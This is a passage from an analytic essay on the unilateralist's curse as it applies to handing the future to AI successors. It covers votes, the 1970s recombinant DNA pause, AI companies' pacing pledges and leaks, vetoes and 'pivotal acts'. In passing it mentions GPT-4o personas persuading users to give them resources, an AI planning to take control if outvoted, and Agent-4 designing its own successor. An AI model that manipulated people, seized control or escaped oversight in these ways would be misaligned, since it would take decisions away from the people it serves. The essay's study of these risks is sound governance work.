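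Future people would live with the result for longest, and nobody can ask them. Someone could vote on their behalf, but who they will be depends on the decision. Most might be human if people keep control, or digital minds who are glad of the handover if people don't. Either way, most of them would exist because of the choice, so their predicted approval is weak evidence that it was right. Future people also can't promise to accept the result, and they would have no way to reject an irreversible handover.

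AI systems may be affected too, if they have interests that matter. But a company can copy an AI, unlike a citizen, and six copies of one system would outvote the five developers every time. If that system judged successors as accurately as one developer, the chance of a mistake at V = −1 would return to 16%. A company also chooses which of its models to release and retrain, so the only AIs available to vote would be those whose views it could tolerate. The clearest case for exclusion would be an AI that intended to take control if the vote rejected succession, but only if somebody could detect that intention.

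An AI could take part without a vote, by presenting evidence and arguing for its interests. The number of copies of it would then make no difference. This would keep most of what the AI could add to the decision's accuracy, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks AIs are entitled to an equal say.

### The dispute over consent

The polls are consistent with Kulveit's claim that most humans want their children to inherit the future, although he cites no polls himself. When he concludes that succession would be illegitimate, he assumes that a widely shared wish is enough to forbid a handover, and that by "children" people mean human children. If most people came to regard AIs as their heirs, his objection would no longer apply.

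Kulveit also thinks that living humans have no moral right to make extinction-level decisions for all potential future humans, or against what their ancestors would have wanted. Even a unanimous vote would not answer this objection. It is persuasive about extinction, but it applies less clearly to a handover that people survive. It also requires some confidence about what the dead and the unborn would want. Many of our ancestors would have been appalled by religious freedom, but few people now treat that as a reason to give it up.

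Bentham's Bulldog replies that participation may matter only because it improves decisions. Voters already leave most decisions to representatives, few people object that children can't vote, and nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer should help choose which treatments to develop.

The comparisons only partly support his argument. Voters can remove their representatives and children grow up, but people might not be able to remove an AI successor. Doctors don't ask the public which drugs to develop, but they do ask a patient before treating her, even if she knows nothing about medicine. A handover seems more like treating a patient than developing a drug.

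Even if he is right that participation has no value in itself, that would not justify a developer acting alone. A majority makes far fewer mistakes than developers who each act alone, so anyone who cares only about good decisions should want a vote before the handover. This instrumental view does remove the objection to letting AIs decide things afterwards, if they decide better. It also favours a small electorate of independent, well-informed judges over a referendum.

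His other reply is that almost all future minds could be digital. He cites an estimate by Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times as many of them as humans, but warns readers not to take the figure literally. If humans kept all the power, these minds might have no political rights. He therefore expects a handover to reduce disenfranchisement overall, and thinks that helping billions of beings would justify taking away one person's vote.

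His argument assumes that the digital minds will exist whether or not there is a handover, that they will have interests, and that AIs will look after those interests better than people would. If humans stayed in charge and never created conscious AIs, there would be no digital minds to disenfranchise. The argument does count heavily against creating such minds in vast numbers and then ignoring what they want. One can accept that and conclude that people should settle the rights of digital minds before creating many of them, which doesn't require a handover.

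It also seems risky to let one developer act on her own calculation. If she counts a quadrillion future beings who would benefit from succession, their interests would outweigh almost any human vote, so she could override the opposition of everyone alive and believe she was being generous. But she might be wrong about whether those beings would exist, be conscious and be well treated. A group has as much reason to check her estimate of V when it includes very large numbers as when it doesn't, and more to lose if the estimate is wrong.

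Bentham's Bulldog offers a compromise that might win a vote. Humans would keep the solar system and a large share of resources, and AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the universe, which most people don't think about much. He admits that people might be horrified if the best use of distant space turned out to be enormous numbers of barely happy lives. Humans would also have to trust the AIs, which would hold nearly all the resources, to honour the agreement. Still, a ballot with this option would give people a better choice than one offering only full succession or none.

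Who votes affects both how well a vote corrects errors and how much legitimacy it confers. A vote among developers can correct their independent errors, but it gives them little right to decide for billions of other people. A referendum has a stronger claim to legitimacy, but it improves accuracy only if voters know something about the successor and don't all learn it from the same source. A randomly chosen panel of citizens who spent months examining the evidence might correct some errors and confer some legitimacy. When people disagree about what is worth wanting and no fact would settle the disagreement, there is no error to correct, so a vote can provide only legitimacy.

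A vote could do neither if the developers or their AIs had shaped the voters' opinions. In the debate over the Statement, Kokotajlo recalled hearing colleagues at OpenAI say they needed to "sell the public on AGI" so that people wouldn't stop them from building it. Kulveit warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy. Some personas of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that hardly anyone would want in charge of the future, have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. A much more capable candidate for successor could probably win strong public support, and the size of its majority would be very weak evidence that it deserved to win.

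## Agreements to hold back: recombinant DNA in 1974–75 and AI in 2026

Decision-makers who can't yet arrange a vote can still agree that nobody will act until they have talked. American biologists did this in 1974, when some feared that recombinant DNA experiments, then new, could spread cancer or untreatable infections. Bostrom and colleagues cite this agreement as a way to lift the curse where no law or custom covers the decision. Several AI companies also promised to hold back in 2026, under much harder conditions.

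### The biologists' pause

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different species. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg and insisted the work stop. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, shows that Berg and Mertz gave up the plan for different reasons. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended the work that winter because he couldn't be certain his staff were safe, which is close to epistemic deference. Mertz's reason was close to moral deference, because she thought society, not scientists, should decide whether a discovery was for society's benefit.

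Their restraint didn't stop anyone else. Mertz and a colleague had meanwhile found and published a very easy way to join pieces of DNA. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hallway, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) got bacteria to copy recombinant DNA, the step that Mertz had refused to take. They used genes for antibiotic resistance instead of a tumour virus, but the result still worried their colleagues, and the National Academy of Sciences asked Berg for advice.

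On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, a later comparison with gene editing, one kind gave bacteria new genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. The signatories also asked colleagues not to link other animal DNA to bacterial DNA "lightly", but their requests did not cover most of biology.

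The usual account is that everyone complied with the moratorium. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* both call it "universally observed". The identical wording suggests that one account came from the other, and Berg was not a neutral witness. But the breach that Yi describes does not contradict them, because it came later, under the rules that replaced the moratorium.

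Several things made the pause easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people best able to do them, Cohen and Boyer, signed the letter. Boyer's laboratory was also a major source of the enzyme that everyone used to cut DNA. European biologists heard about the letter before it came out. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a meeting in Ghent that May where the audience broadly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The signatories also asked only for a delay until a conference could meet.

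The scientists disagreed about the danger. At a meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale had argued that even five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research would save. He wanted what was best for everyone, but if each laboratory had followed its own judgment, someone like him would have decided for the rest by going ahead.

### What replaced the pause

The conference opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. The participants decided, over loud objections from a few, that the research should resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, published the guidelines in July 1976. They matched each type of experiment to a level of protection, from ordinary laboratory practice up to airlocks and showers. Some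 experiments required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory.

Congress passed no law. The NIH funded the vast majority of the projects, however, and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules.

The guidelines let scientists find out who had been right without risking much, and scientists relaxed the rules as they learned that the dangers were small. Berg writes that researchers have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments with no documented hazard to public health. So the optimists were correct, and the pause delayed useful research by about seven months. The case shows that competitors can stop together, but not that stopping prevented a disaster.

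It is also hard to imagine a safeguard for a handover equivalent to the weakened bacteria used in recombinant DNA research. People can test an AI in a company or a ministry, but an AI that they can still contain hasn't taken over.

The arrangement came under strain once the research could make money. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods in November 1974, during the pause that both men had signed on to. Cohen later argued that the patent would let the university make companies follow the safety rules. In early 1977 a UCSF researcher who was trying to clone the insulin gene used bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues kept working with the results after discovering the breach, and destroyed them only later. An observer of Boyer's laboratory in those years found that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

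Scientists at Genentech, the company Boyer co-founded, lawfully avoided the guidelines by building an artificial gene, because the guidelines covered natural ones. Critics also pointed out that the guidelines didn't cover privately funded work.

Berg doubts that a conference like Asilomar would work for disputes driven by economic self-interest or deep conflicts of values, and succession involves both. The organisers in 1975 kept values off the agenda. David Baltimore told the opening session to leave out the genetic engineering of humans and the military uses of the technology. The planners had also considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss who should control the research, but didn't. Leaving these questions out made it easier to agree about laboratory safety. Developers could also set values aside to agree on how to test a successor, but they would have to consider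 values to decide whether to accept one.

### One developer who holds back

Berg's experience between 1971 and 1974 roughly matches the model's prediction. Suppose some of the five developers promise never to hand over to a successor with V = −1, while the others follow their own estimates.

| Developers who hold back | Chance that one of the others hands over |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 40% |
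| 3 | 29% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 5 | 0% |

The first promise lowers the risk by only 8 percentage points, because any of the other four developers could still make the mistake. The fifth and last promise lowers it by 16 points. An agreement that most developers have signed can therefore still leave much of the risk.

The table's figures apply if the developers who hold back are typical, but volunteers are more likely to be the worried ones. The risk falls to 18% if the developer with the highest of the five estimates withdraws, but stays at 58% if the one with the lowest withdraws, because the highest estimate still determines the outcome. The developers whose promises would reduce the risk most are also the least inclined to make them.

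Holding back does little harm in this model, though, because if the successor is good (V = +1), the other four developers all wrongly decline only about 6 times in 10,000.

A developer can achieve more if she examines the successor first and then refuses in public, because her refusal gives the others evidence. On the prior used earlier, another developer whose own estimate is +1 expects V to be +0.5, but only about +0.06 once she learns that an equally competent rival studied the same successor and judged it bad. If all four remaining developers adjust for the refusal, each needs an estimate above 0.84 before handing over, and the chance that any of them hands over when V = −1 falls from one in two to about one in eight.

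A blanket promise made years in advance gives them no such evidence, since it would be the same for a good successor and a bad one. Rivals might also ignore a refusal if they thought the developer was only trying to look responsible.

### The curse and the race

AI companies usually say they can't hold back because they are in a race, which is a different problem from the curse. Under the curse, developers share an aim, and one of them acts because she overestimates V. In a race, a developer may know that V is negative and act anyway, either because she gains by being first or because she fears that somebody worse will win.

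One way to tell the curse apart from a race driven by fear is to ask what a developer would do if she were certain that nobody else would act. Under the curse she would still go ahead, because she thinks the handover is good, whereas a developer racing out of fear would stop.

Suppose two developers each consider their own successor worth −1 and the other's −3. If each is sure the other will wait, both wait. But if one thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will hand over, her expected loss from waiting is more than 1, so she hands over first. Comparing estimates of V doesn't help, because both already agree that a handover would be bad. Each needs proof that the other is waiting. If a developer wants the prize for herself, even proof won't stop her, and only a penalty or the loss of her computers will.

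Fear of a rival also makes the curse worse. Suppose all five developers have the same successor, with V = −1, but each wrongly believes that if she waits, there is a 50% chance that a rival will hand over to something worth −3. Waiting then seems worth −1.5, so she hands over if her estimate is above −1.5 rather than 0. The chance that at least one of them hands over rises from 58% to over 99%.

Such fears are also estimates, and can be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues describe Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He told nobody, and other physicists may have done the same. When war broke out, he concluded that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after coming to believe that he had overestimated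 the German threat.

If several people can start a race, the one most afraid of the enemy is likely to start it. The others then have a real reason to be afraid, even if they had none before.

### Whether someone else will do it anyway

A developer who has doubts about a handover may tell herself that refusing is pointless. The fullest defence of this idea comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that people have far less control over technology than they think, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

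They start by observing that inventions depend on earlier ones, and that once those exist, several people tend to make the next one at about the same time. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Even the Aztecs and the Spanish, separated for more than 10,000 years, had both developed irrigation, currency and tax officials.

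Barnett and colleagues also argue that societies give up a technology only when they can manage without it. The United States could nearly abandon new nuclear power because it had coal and gas, but many countries built nuclear weapons because nothing else was as powerful. The American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. They accept that human cloning looks like an exception, but point out that its advantages would take decades to appear. AI offers large advantages quickly, so they expect every ban on it to fail.

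This argument is about automating work. An economy without human workers could still have human rulers, although *Gradual Disempowerment* gives good reasons to doubt that this would last. Nuclear weapons are also a weaker example than they seem. Nine countries have them, but nobody has used one in war since 1945. Handing power to AI is more like using a nuclear weapon than owning one, because a company can build a system that is able to rule and still not let it.

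The history of simultaneous invention supports one part of the curse, that many people can often do what one person declines to do. But a developer can try to estimate the probability that someone else will do it. Suppose she has a favourable estimate of a successor with V = −1. If she refuses to hand over, there is a 50% chance that none of the other four developers goes ahead, and a 21% chance even with nine others. If she acts, there is no chance of avoiding a handover. She would gain nothing by going first even if another handover were certain.

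The inevitability argument is stronger in a race, where it matters who goes first, but there, believing that the outcome is inevitable can help bring it about. In the example with two developers, each waits as long as she thinks the other probably will too. If both read that the outcome is inevitable and believe it, neither waits.

Barnett and colleagues also concede that people might delay or regulate a technology, even if they can't prevent it. Recombinant DNA, for example, still arrived, but after a pause and with containment rules. Delay is very valuable if people use it to improve their estimates, and it can also change which successor is available.

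They also oppose delay because they think full automation would bring enormous benefits, including cures that could greatly extend billions of lives. Whether a developer is justified in hurrying depends on whether they are right about those benefits, not on whether automation is inevitable. Luke Drago, who runs a rival start-up of sorts, disagrees with them about whether people can control technology's course. In *Technocalvinism*, he argues that people can choose to develop some technologies before others, a strategy known as differential technology development.

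### The promises of 2026

The promises that AI companies made in 2026 are about speed and safety, not succession itself, but they would still be an obstacle for a developer who welcomed succession.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*) that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. This is a race argument, and it makes some sense on the figures above. While a company has a long lead, it is the only decider, so its pause removes the whole risk until the lead ends, whereas a pause by one of five equal rivals removes 8 points. But Anthropic would judge its own lead and safeguards, so the new rule wouldn't restrain a successionist in charge there unless she wanted it to.

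In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Signatories include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Such knowledge is useful in a race driven by fear, where each developer would stop if the others did, but they need to know this about one another. However, the statement is not binding, and a developer who welcomed succession would mainly learn from it that her rivals might be willing to wait while she went ahead.

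Two months later Amodei himself called for a slower pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that refusing to build AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", but that building it too fast is reckless. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his three-step plan. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

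*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, but they didn't all mean the same thing by it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping capabilities from the public would not prevent a handover inside a company. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 gets to design its own successor without having been released to the public.

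Evaluators might notice something like that, and they could raise the alarm, but they would have no veto. Their main job would be to check whether a company follows its stated practices, so a company whose policy allowed an AI to design its successor would pass. Zvi Mowshowitz also doubts that evaluators are getting the access they were promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that the companies have let evaluators in but do not treat them like employees, partly to protect trade secrets.

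Dave Karpf objects to letting the technology industry regulate itself at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell its shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is real. His objection doesn't depend on motives, because the unilateralist's curse applies to sincere executives too.

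On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). An auditor could embarrass a company that was planning a handover to AI, and a board committee could slow it down if its members disagreed with the chief executive. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary accord, and this one would do little to restrain a successionist with a loyal board.

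### A delay and two proposals

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to making them safer. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. A leading company has set back its own work, which is more convincing than a statement. But only one developer is holding back, the delay is short, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

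Amodei seems to know this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he asks for a federal law because only a law would bind everybody. Under his principles, companies would have to assess risks before each training run, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. The law would also limit how quickly AI can improve itself. According to the fuller Chinese version of the news report, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend that period considerably.

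This would restrain a successionist more than anything else the companies proposed in 2026. It would apply to her whether or not she agreed, and it would apply early, when people start to trust an AI to build its successor. But the principles concern dangerous models, so a company that had tested a model to the regulator's satisfaction could still put it in charge. A law against handovers would have to specify who may give an AI final authority over what, and none of these principles does.

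A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, addressed the subject more directly in a statement arguing that humanity must keep control of the future. They want a limit on how much more intelligent than people an AI may be, which companies could raise as safety methods improve. OpenAI says it would rather give up superintelligence than create it if that meant losing human control. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI division, has likewise said that people must never accept AI control of society.

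These are the plainest rejections of succession by anyone in a position to bring it about. But Altman and Brockman named no penalty for a company that breaks the limit and no role for the government. OpenAI's chief scientist also admitted that laboratories calculate the proposed measure of intelligence in different ways. Someone with Larry Page's reported views who took over one of these companies could withdraw such a promise as easily as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause.

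AI companies that want to promise more may run into competition law, a problem Berg and his colleagues did not have in 1974. An agreement among rivals to slow down can look like a cartel, and OpenAI has asked legislators whether such an agreement would be legal.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. The answer would help show which problem the companies have. If it is yes, Amodei is in a race and needs a way to check on the others. If it is no, he thinks going ahead is good in itself, and a treaty that resolved every fear about China still wouldn't persuade him to stop.

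### Where institutions contain the curse

Armstrong's 2016 reply to Bostrom and colleagues gives a reason to worry less about the curse. Societies often work well even though individuals act on bad estimates, because other people catch the mistakes. In his example, a researcher's software finds a molecule that might treat malaria but could have side effects. Many other people are searching for such molecules, so she may well be the most optimistic of them. She should send it on anyway, because many later stages of drug development exist to find side effects. Entrepreneurs, too, mostly pursue ideas that the majority rightly thinks are worthless, and an economy benefits from letting them try.

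Armstrong makes three exceptions. Institutions are bad at handling very unlikely disasters, because memories of the last one fade. When critics challenged experiments that made flu viruses more dangerous, the researchers relied on the internal reviews they used for ordinary work. Institutions also fail where regulation is weak, as it was in the 1920s when companies began adding lead to petrol. And they are usually slow to respond to new technologies, which a large company can make popular before anyone regulates them. He thought future AI would fall under all three exceptions.

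The promises made in 2026 have begun to supply some of the missing checks, but a check can prevent a mistaken handover only if it comes beforehand. If the malaria researcher is wrong about a molecule, other people can catch the mistake by testing it before a patient takes it. After a handover, people who spotted a mistake would have to persuade the successor to correct it.

### The most permissive country

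A national law could provide that check inside one country. Bostrom and colleagues warn that deferring to national laws can create a new unilateralist situation among nations, in which the nation with the most favourable view of the initiative is the most likely to allow it. A developer who is willing to move can look for a country that will approve the project. In the earlier example of countries with expert panels, the chance that at least one approves the bad successor rises from 15% with five countries to 47% with twenty.

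Amodei's proposal would deal with this problem inside the United States by making the federal law a minimum that states may exceed, so that no state could attract developers by requiring less. Abroad, he would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and guard against the theft of AI models. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, these measures abroad reduce the number of deciders without needing anyone's agreement.

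It also makes agreement harder. After the 1975 conference, other countries issued guidelines comparable to the American ones, and none of them thought that cloning genes first would let it dominate the world. The replies to Amodei's September essay were very different. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook". A government that believes its rivals are slowing down only to shut it out has a strong reason to allow the work they restrict.

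## Acting alone to leak or to block: the case against conformity

Under a vote, a moratorium or a law, a person who disagrees with the group is still expected to hold back. Daniel Ellsberg, an American military analyst, instead acted alone in 1971 when he gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret government study that showed how hopeless the US military situation in Vietnam was. Most people with clearance to read the study presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, as one proposed rule against the curse recommends, he would have kept the papers secret.

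Bostrom and colleagues raise this case against their own principle. They also concede that the world might not have been better off if everyone had always followed the principle, since mavericks started much of what people now call progress while most of their contemporaries opposed them. A developer who favours succession and someone who wants to stop her could each claim to be such a maverick.

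### Why the record might mislead

One of Bostrom and colleagues' three replies is that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more dramatic. That is possible, but they offer no count, and some failures are memorable too, such as Austin's release of rabbits in Australia.

They also suggest that Ellsberg needn't have limited his imagined vote to people with clearance. Many outsiders would have wanted him to publish, so a wider vote might have gone his way. But a decider who can choose the electorate can often find one that agrees with her. For succession, widening the electorate points towards restraint, because the outsiders would again be members of the public, and most Americans tell pollsters that they want humans to stay in control of AI.

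In their last reply, they accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall. Scholars in the past were probably far too deferential to authority. The curse would still be real, but it may have offset this worse problem by bringing the amount of independent action closer to the right level.

The same thing could happen inside an AI company. Suppose twenty employees know about a secret plan for a handover, and each could leak it. Let V now be the value of the leak, with the same errors and prior as before.

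| What each employee needs before she leaks | Harmful leak (V = −1) | Useful leak (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any estimate above 0 | 97% | over 99% |
| An estimate above 1.8, about the best threshold for twenty people | 5% | 99% |
| An estimate above 2, because she fears for her job | 3% | 97% |
| An estimate above 3.8, for both reasons | under 0.1% | 5% |

Fear for their jobs makes these employees about as cautious as they should be. If they also deferred to their silent colleagues, they would be correcting for the curse twice, and useful leaks would almost never happen. An employee should also give her colleagues' silence less weight as evidence against leaking if she thinks they are afraid.

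A developer deciding on a handover may face much less pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues point out that scientists now win honours and prizes for originality and for being first, so the old bias against acting alone may have mostly gone. If so, little of that bias would remain for the curse to offset.

What a leaker releases also matters. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at The Progressive, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. They argued that secrecy kept the public from scrutinizing nuclear policy, and that ending the secrecy was worth the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa build the bomb.

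Ellsberg's leak helped people judge a policy, while The Progressive's article could also have helped them make a weapon. An employee who reveals a planned handover resembles Ellsberg, because more people can then judge the plan before anyone carries it out. An employee who leaks the successor's weights, hoping to stop one company from controlling it, gives more people the power to decide on a handover alone, which makes a mistaken one more likely.

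### The case for mavericks

David Hornbein defends unilateral action more generally in his LessWrong essay *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good* (2020). His heroes include Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a nuclear alarm to be false, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who told his colleagues to wash their hands. He also names Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery.

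Hornbein thinks conformity needs no encouragement, because loyalty and fear of punishment already hold people back and better ways of doing things are hard to find. He says that in fields that need special caution, such as weapons, people already understand the dangers, and altruists acting alone are at most a small part of the problem. He therefore thinks anyone who wants to stop an action should argue about its specific harms instead of appealing to a general rule.

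He is right to ask for specific harms, but people disagree about what harms succession would cause, and some people who have led AI companies may sincerely think it would be good. His examples also mostly lie outside the model, which assumes that people share an aim and differ in their estimates of how to achieve it. Tubman and the slaveholders had different aims. A commenter on his essay says the Pentagon Papers don't fit either, because most of the people who kept them secret had been involved in what the papers revealed. Their silence was weak evidence about the common good. Petrov fits the model better, but he is famous for not passing on a warning, so he is more like someone who blocks an action than someone who takes one.

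Another commenter points out that a majority doesn't always represent many independent opinions. If 90% of people take their view from one guru, and the other 10% follow many different teachers but all think the guru is wrong, the minority may be better evidence. Suppose five developers all copy one adviser, who is right 84% of the time, and three independent experts of the same accuracy disagree with him. The developers would outvote the experts, but if good and bad successors are equally common, the odds are about 28 to 1 that the experts are right.

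Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, becomes more confident in a conclusion than any one forecaster when forecasters who don't usually agree all reach it. But a group can combine views this way only if its members are willing to think that everyone else is wrong, and people who worry about the curse may discourage that. The commenter proposes that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally" by building their own models of the world, then combining many models when they choose important actions.

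This seems to be the best idea from the debate, and it fits moral deference well. A developer who thinks succession would be wonderful should be free to say so, publish her reasons and try to persuade people. If she instead changed her stated opinion to match her colleagues', they would lose the information that makes combining opinions worthwhile. This approach is harder to follow in an emergency, or when explaining a danger would help someone cause it.

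### Whether history covers a handover

A third commenter thinks unilateral action is good "until it suddenly isn't". They argue that if the inventor of the machine gun had refrained, someone else would have invented it slightly later, but that new inventions could end human history. Another participant replies that people in every age could have said this, and that feared innovations have so far not turned out really badly for humanity as a whole.

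That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because we could not have observed a case in which an invention killed everyone. Most of the famous mavericks also needed other people's cooperation after they had acted. One commenter says of the printing press that a text has no effect unless people are willing to read and spread it. Semmelweis's colleagues could ignore his advice, and if he had been wrong, doctors would have wasted some time washing their hands. People who disagreed with a handover to AI couldn't ignore it in the same way.

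History provides some evidence that majorities are often wrong about new ideas and that institutions punish dissent too much, and both could be true of majorities and institutions that reject AI successors. But it provides little evidence about how often a permanent transfer of power turns out well. Armstrong argues that the less useful past experience is, the more people have to rely on theory. For a handover, that means giving the model more weight than past examples of heroic dissenters.

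### When one refusal is enough

Giving everyone a veto would prevent almost every mistaken handover, but it would also let one person's mistake block a good one. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel promises to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr stays in the underworld. The giantess is a blocker, someone who can stop an initiative that needs everyone's consent. Bostrom and colleagues show that this is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the lowest estimate of the initiative's value determines whether it goes ahead.

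Each developer approves a good successor (V = +1) 84% of the time. If all five must approve, the chance that it passes is 0.841^5, or 42%. The chance is 71% with two developers and 18% with ten. Five developers would all approve a bad successor (V = −1) only about once in 10,000 times.

Zack M. Davis notes in *The heckler’s veto is also subject to the unilateralist’s curse* (2020) that a board of reviewers is subject to the curse if any one of them can censor a post. He also suspects that people sometimes invoke the curse to protect a group's power. A commenter replied that the reviewers could vote instead. A safety board at an AI company could do the same.

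If they can't vote, a pessimist should raise her estimate, just as an enthusiast should lower his, because a veto matters only when everyone else has approved. With the prior used earlier, if her estimate of −1 is the lowest of five, she should expect V to be about +0.09. If a refusal would be final, each of the five should veto only when her estimate is below −1.13. The group then accepts a good successor 92% of the time instead of 42%, but accepts a bad one 5% of the time.

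Some people do seem to reason this way. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites a 2000 study by Guarnaschelli and colleagues, which found that individual jurors' behaviour follows the strategic logic of a unanimity rule, although the theory predicts the whole jury's decision less well. The adjustment would be uncomfortable in a handover, because a developer with an estimate of −1 would be agreeing to something that, on her own evidence, would harm everyone. Like the enthusiast, she should adjust less if she thinks the others are biased.

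Whether it is better to let anyone act or to let anyone block depends on which mistakes people can correct. Suppose good initiatives (V = +1) and bad ones (V = −1) are equally common. The table gives the average value to the group per initiative considered.

| What happens after a mistake | Anyone may act | Everyone must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Every mistake is permanent | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| People reverse a bad initiative after a tenth of the harm | 0.47 | 0.21 |
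| People approve a good initiative later, for nine-tenths of its value | 0.21 | 0.47 |

When every mistake is permanent, the two rules are equally bad, and both do worse than a majority vote, which still scores 0.47. Hornbein's case for mavericks is strongest in the second row, because people could usually drop a bad idea after trying it. A handover belongs in the third row if people can reconsider a refusal but can't reverse an acceptance.

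### Stopping everyone else

A developer usually can't prevent succession just by refusing, because her rivals can still go ahead. Similarly, a commenter on Davis's post observes that when one member of the UN Security Council vetoes an action, other countries can often take it anyway. Someone acting alone to prevent succession would have to stop the other developers by force or sabotage, which would itself be a unilateral initiative. If several developers were able to do this, the one most afraid of succession would be the most likely to act.

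AI safety researchers have debated something close to this under the name "pivotal act", a single act large enough to change humanity's course. The usual example is a developer who builds a safe AI and uses it to shut down all other AI projects. One of these researchers, Nate Soares, thinks somebody will probably have to do something of the kind. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he writes that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but since there isn't one, the job falls to whoever is in a position to prevent the catastrophe, and he doubts a committee would do it well.

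But Soares also thinks it morally imperative that a small group not decide directly how the future goes. In his view, the people who act should end the immediate danger and leave lasting decisions to a later process that allows for moral progress. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had permanently fixed their morals 2,000 years ago. He sees no value in delay for its own sake, and would prefer a short period of reflection to a long one if it were enough.

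By this standard, a developer may not install a permanent successor just because she thinks it wise, and she may not use her AI to enforce human rule forever. She could justify stopping a handover only if she left people able to choose one later.

The best objection in the comments is that there is no neutral process for deciding the future. Whoever chooses the process has to decide whose values count and how to combine them, and those decisions reflect the chooser's own values. The commenter thinks this is fine as long as people admit it. A defender of Soares replied that people may come to agree on the most important moral questions, such as slavery, and that the universe is large enough for them to live differently where they still disagree.

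The choice of process could decide whether AI succeeds humans. A process open only to humans would probably keep humans in charge, while one that gave votes to billions of copies of an AI might not. Whoever sets up the process is therefore not neutral. Soares's distinction is still useful, because a process that people can amend leaves them far more to decide than a permanent ruler does.

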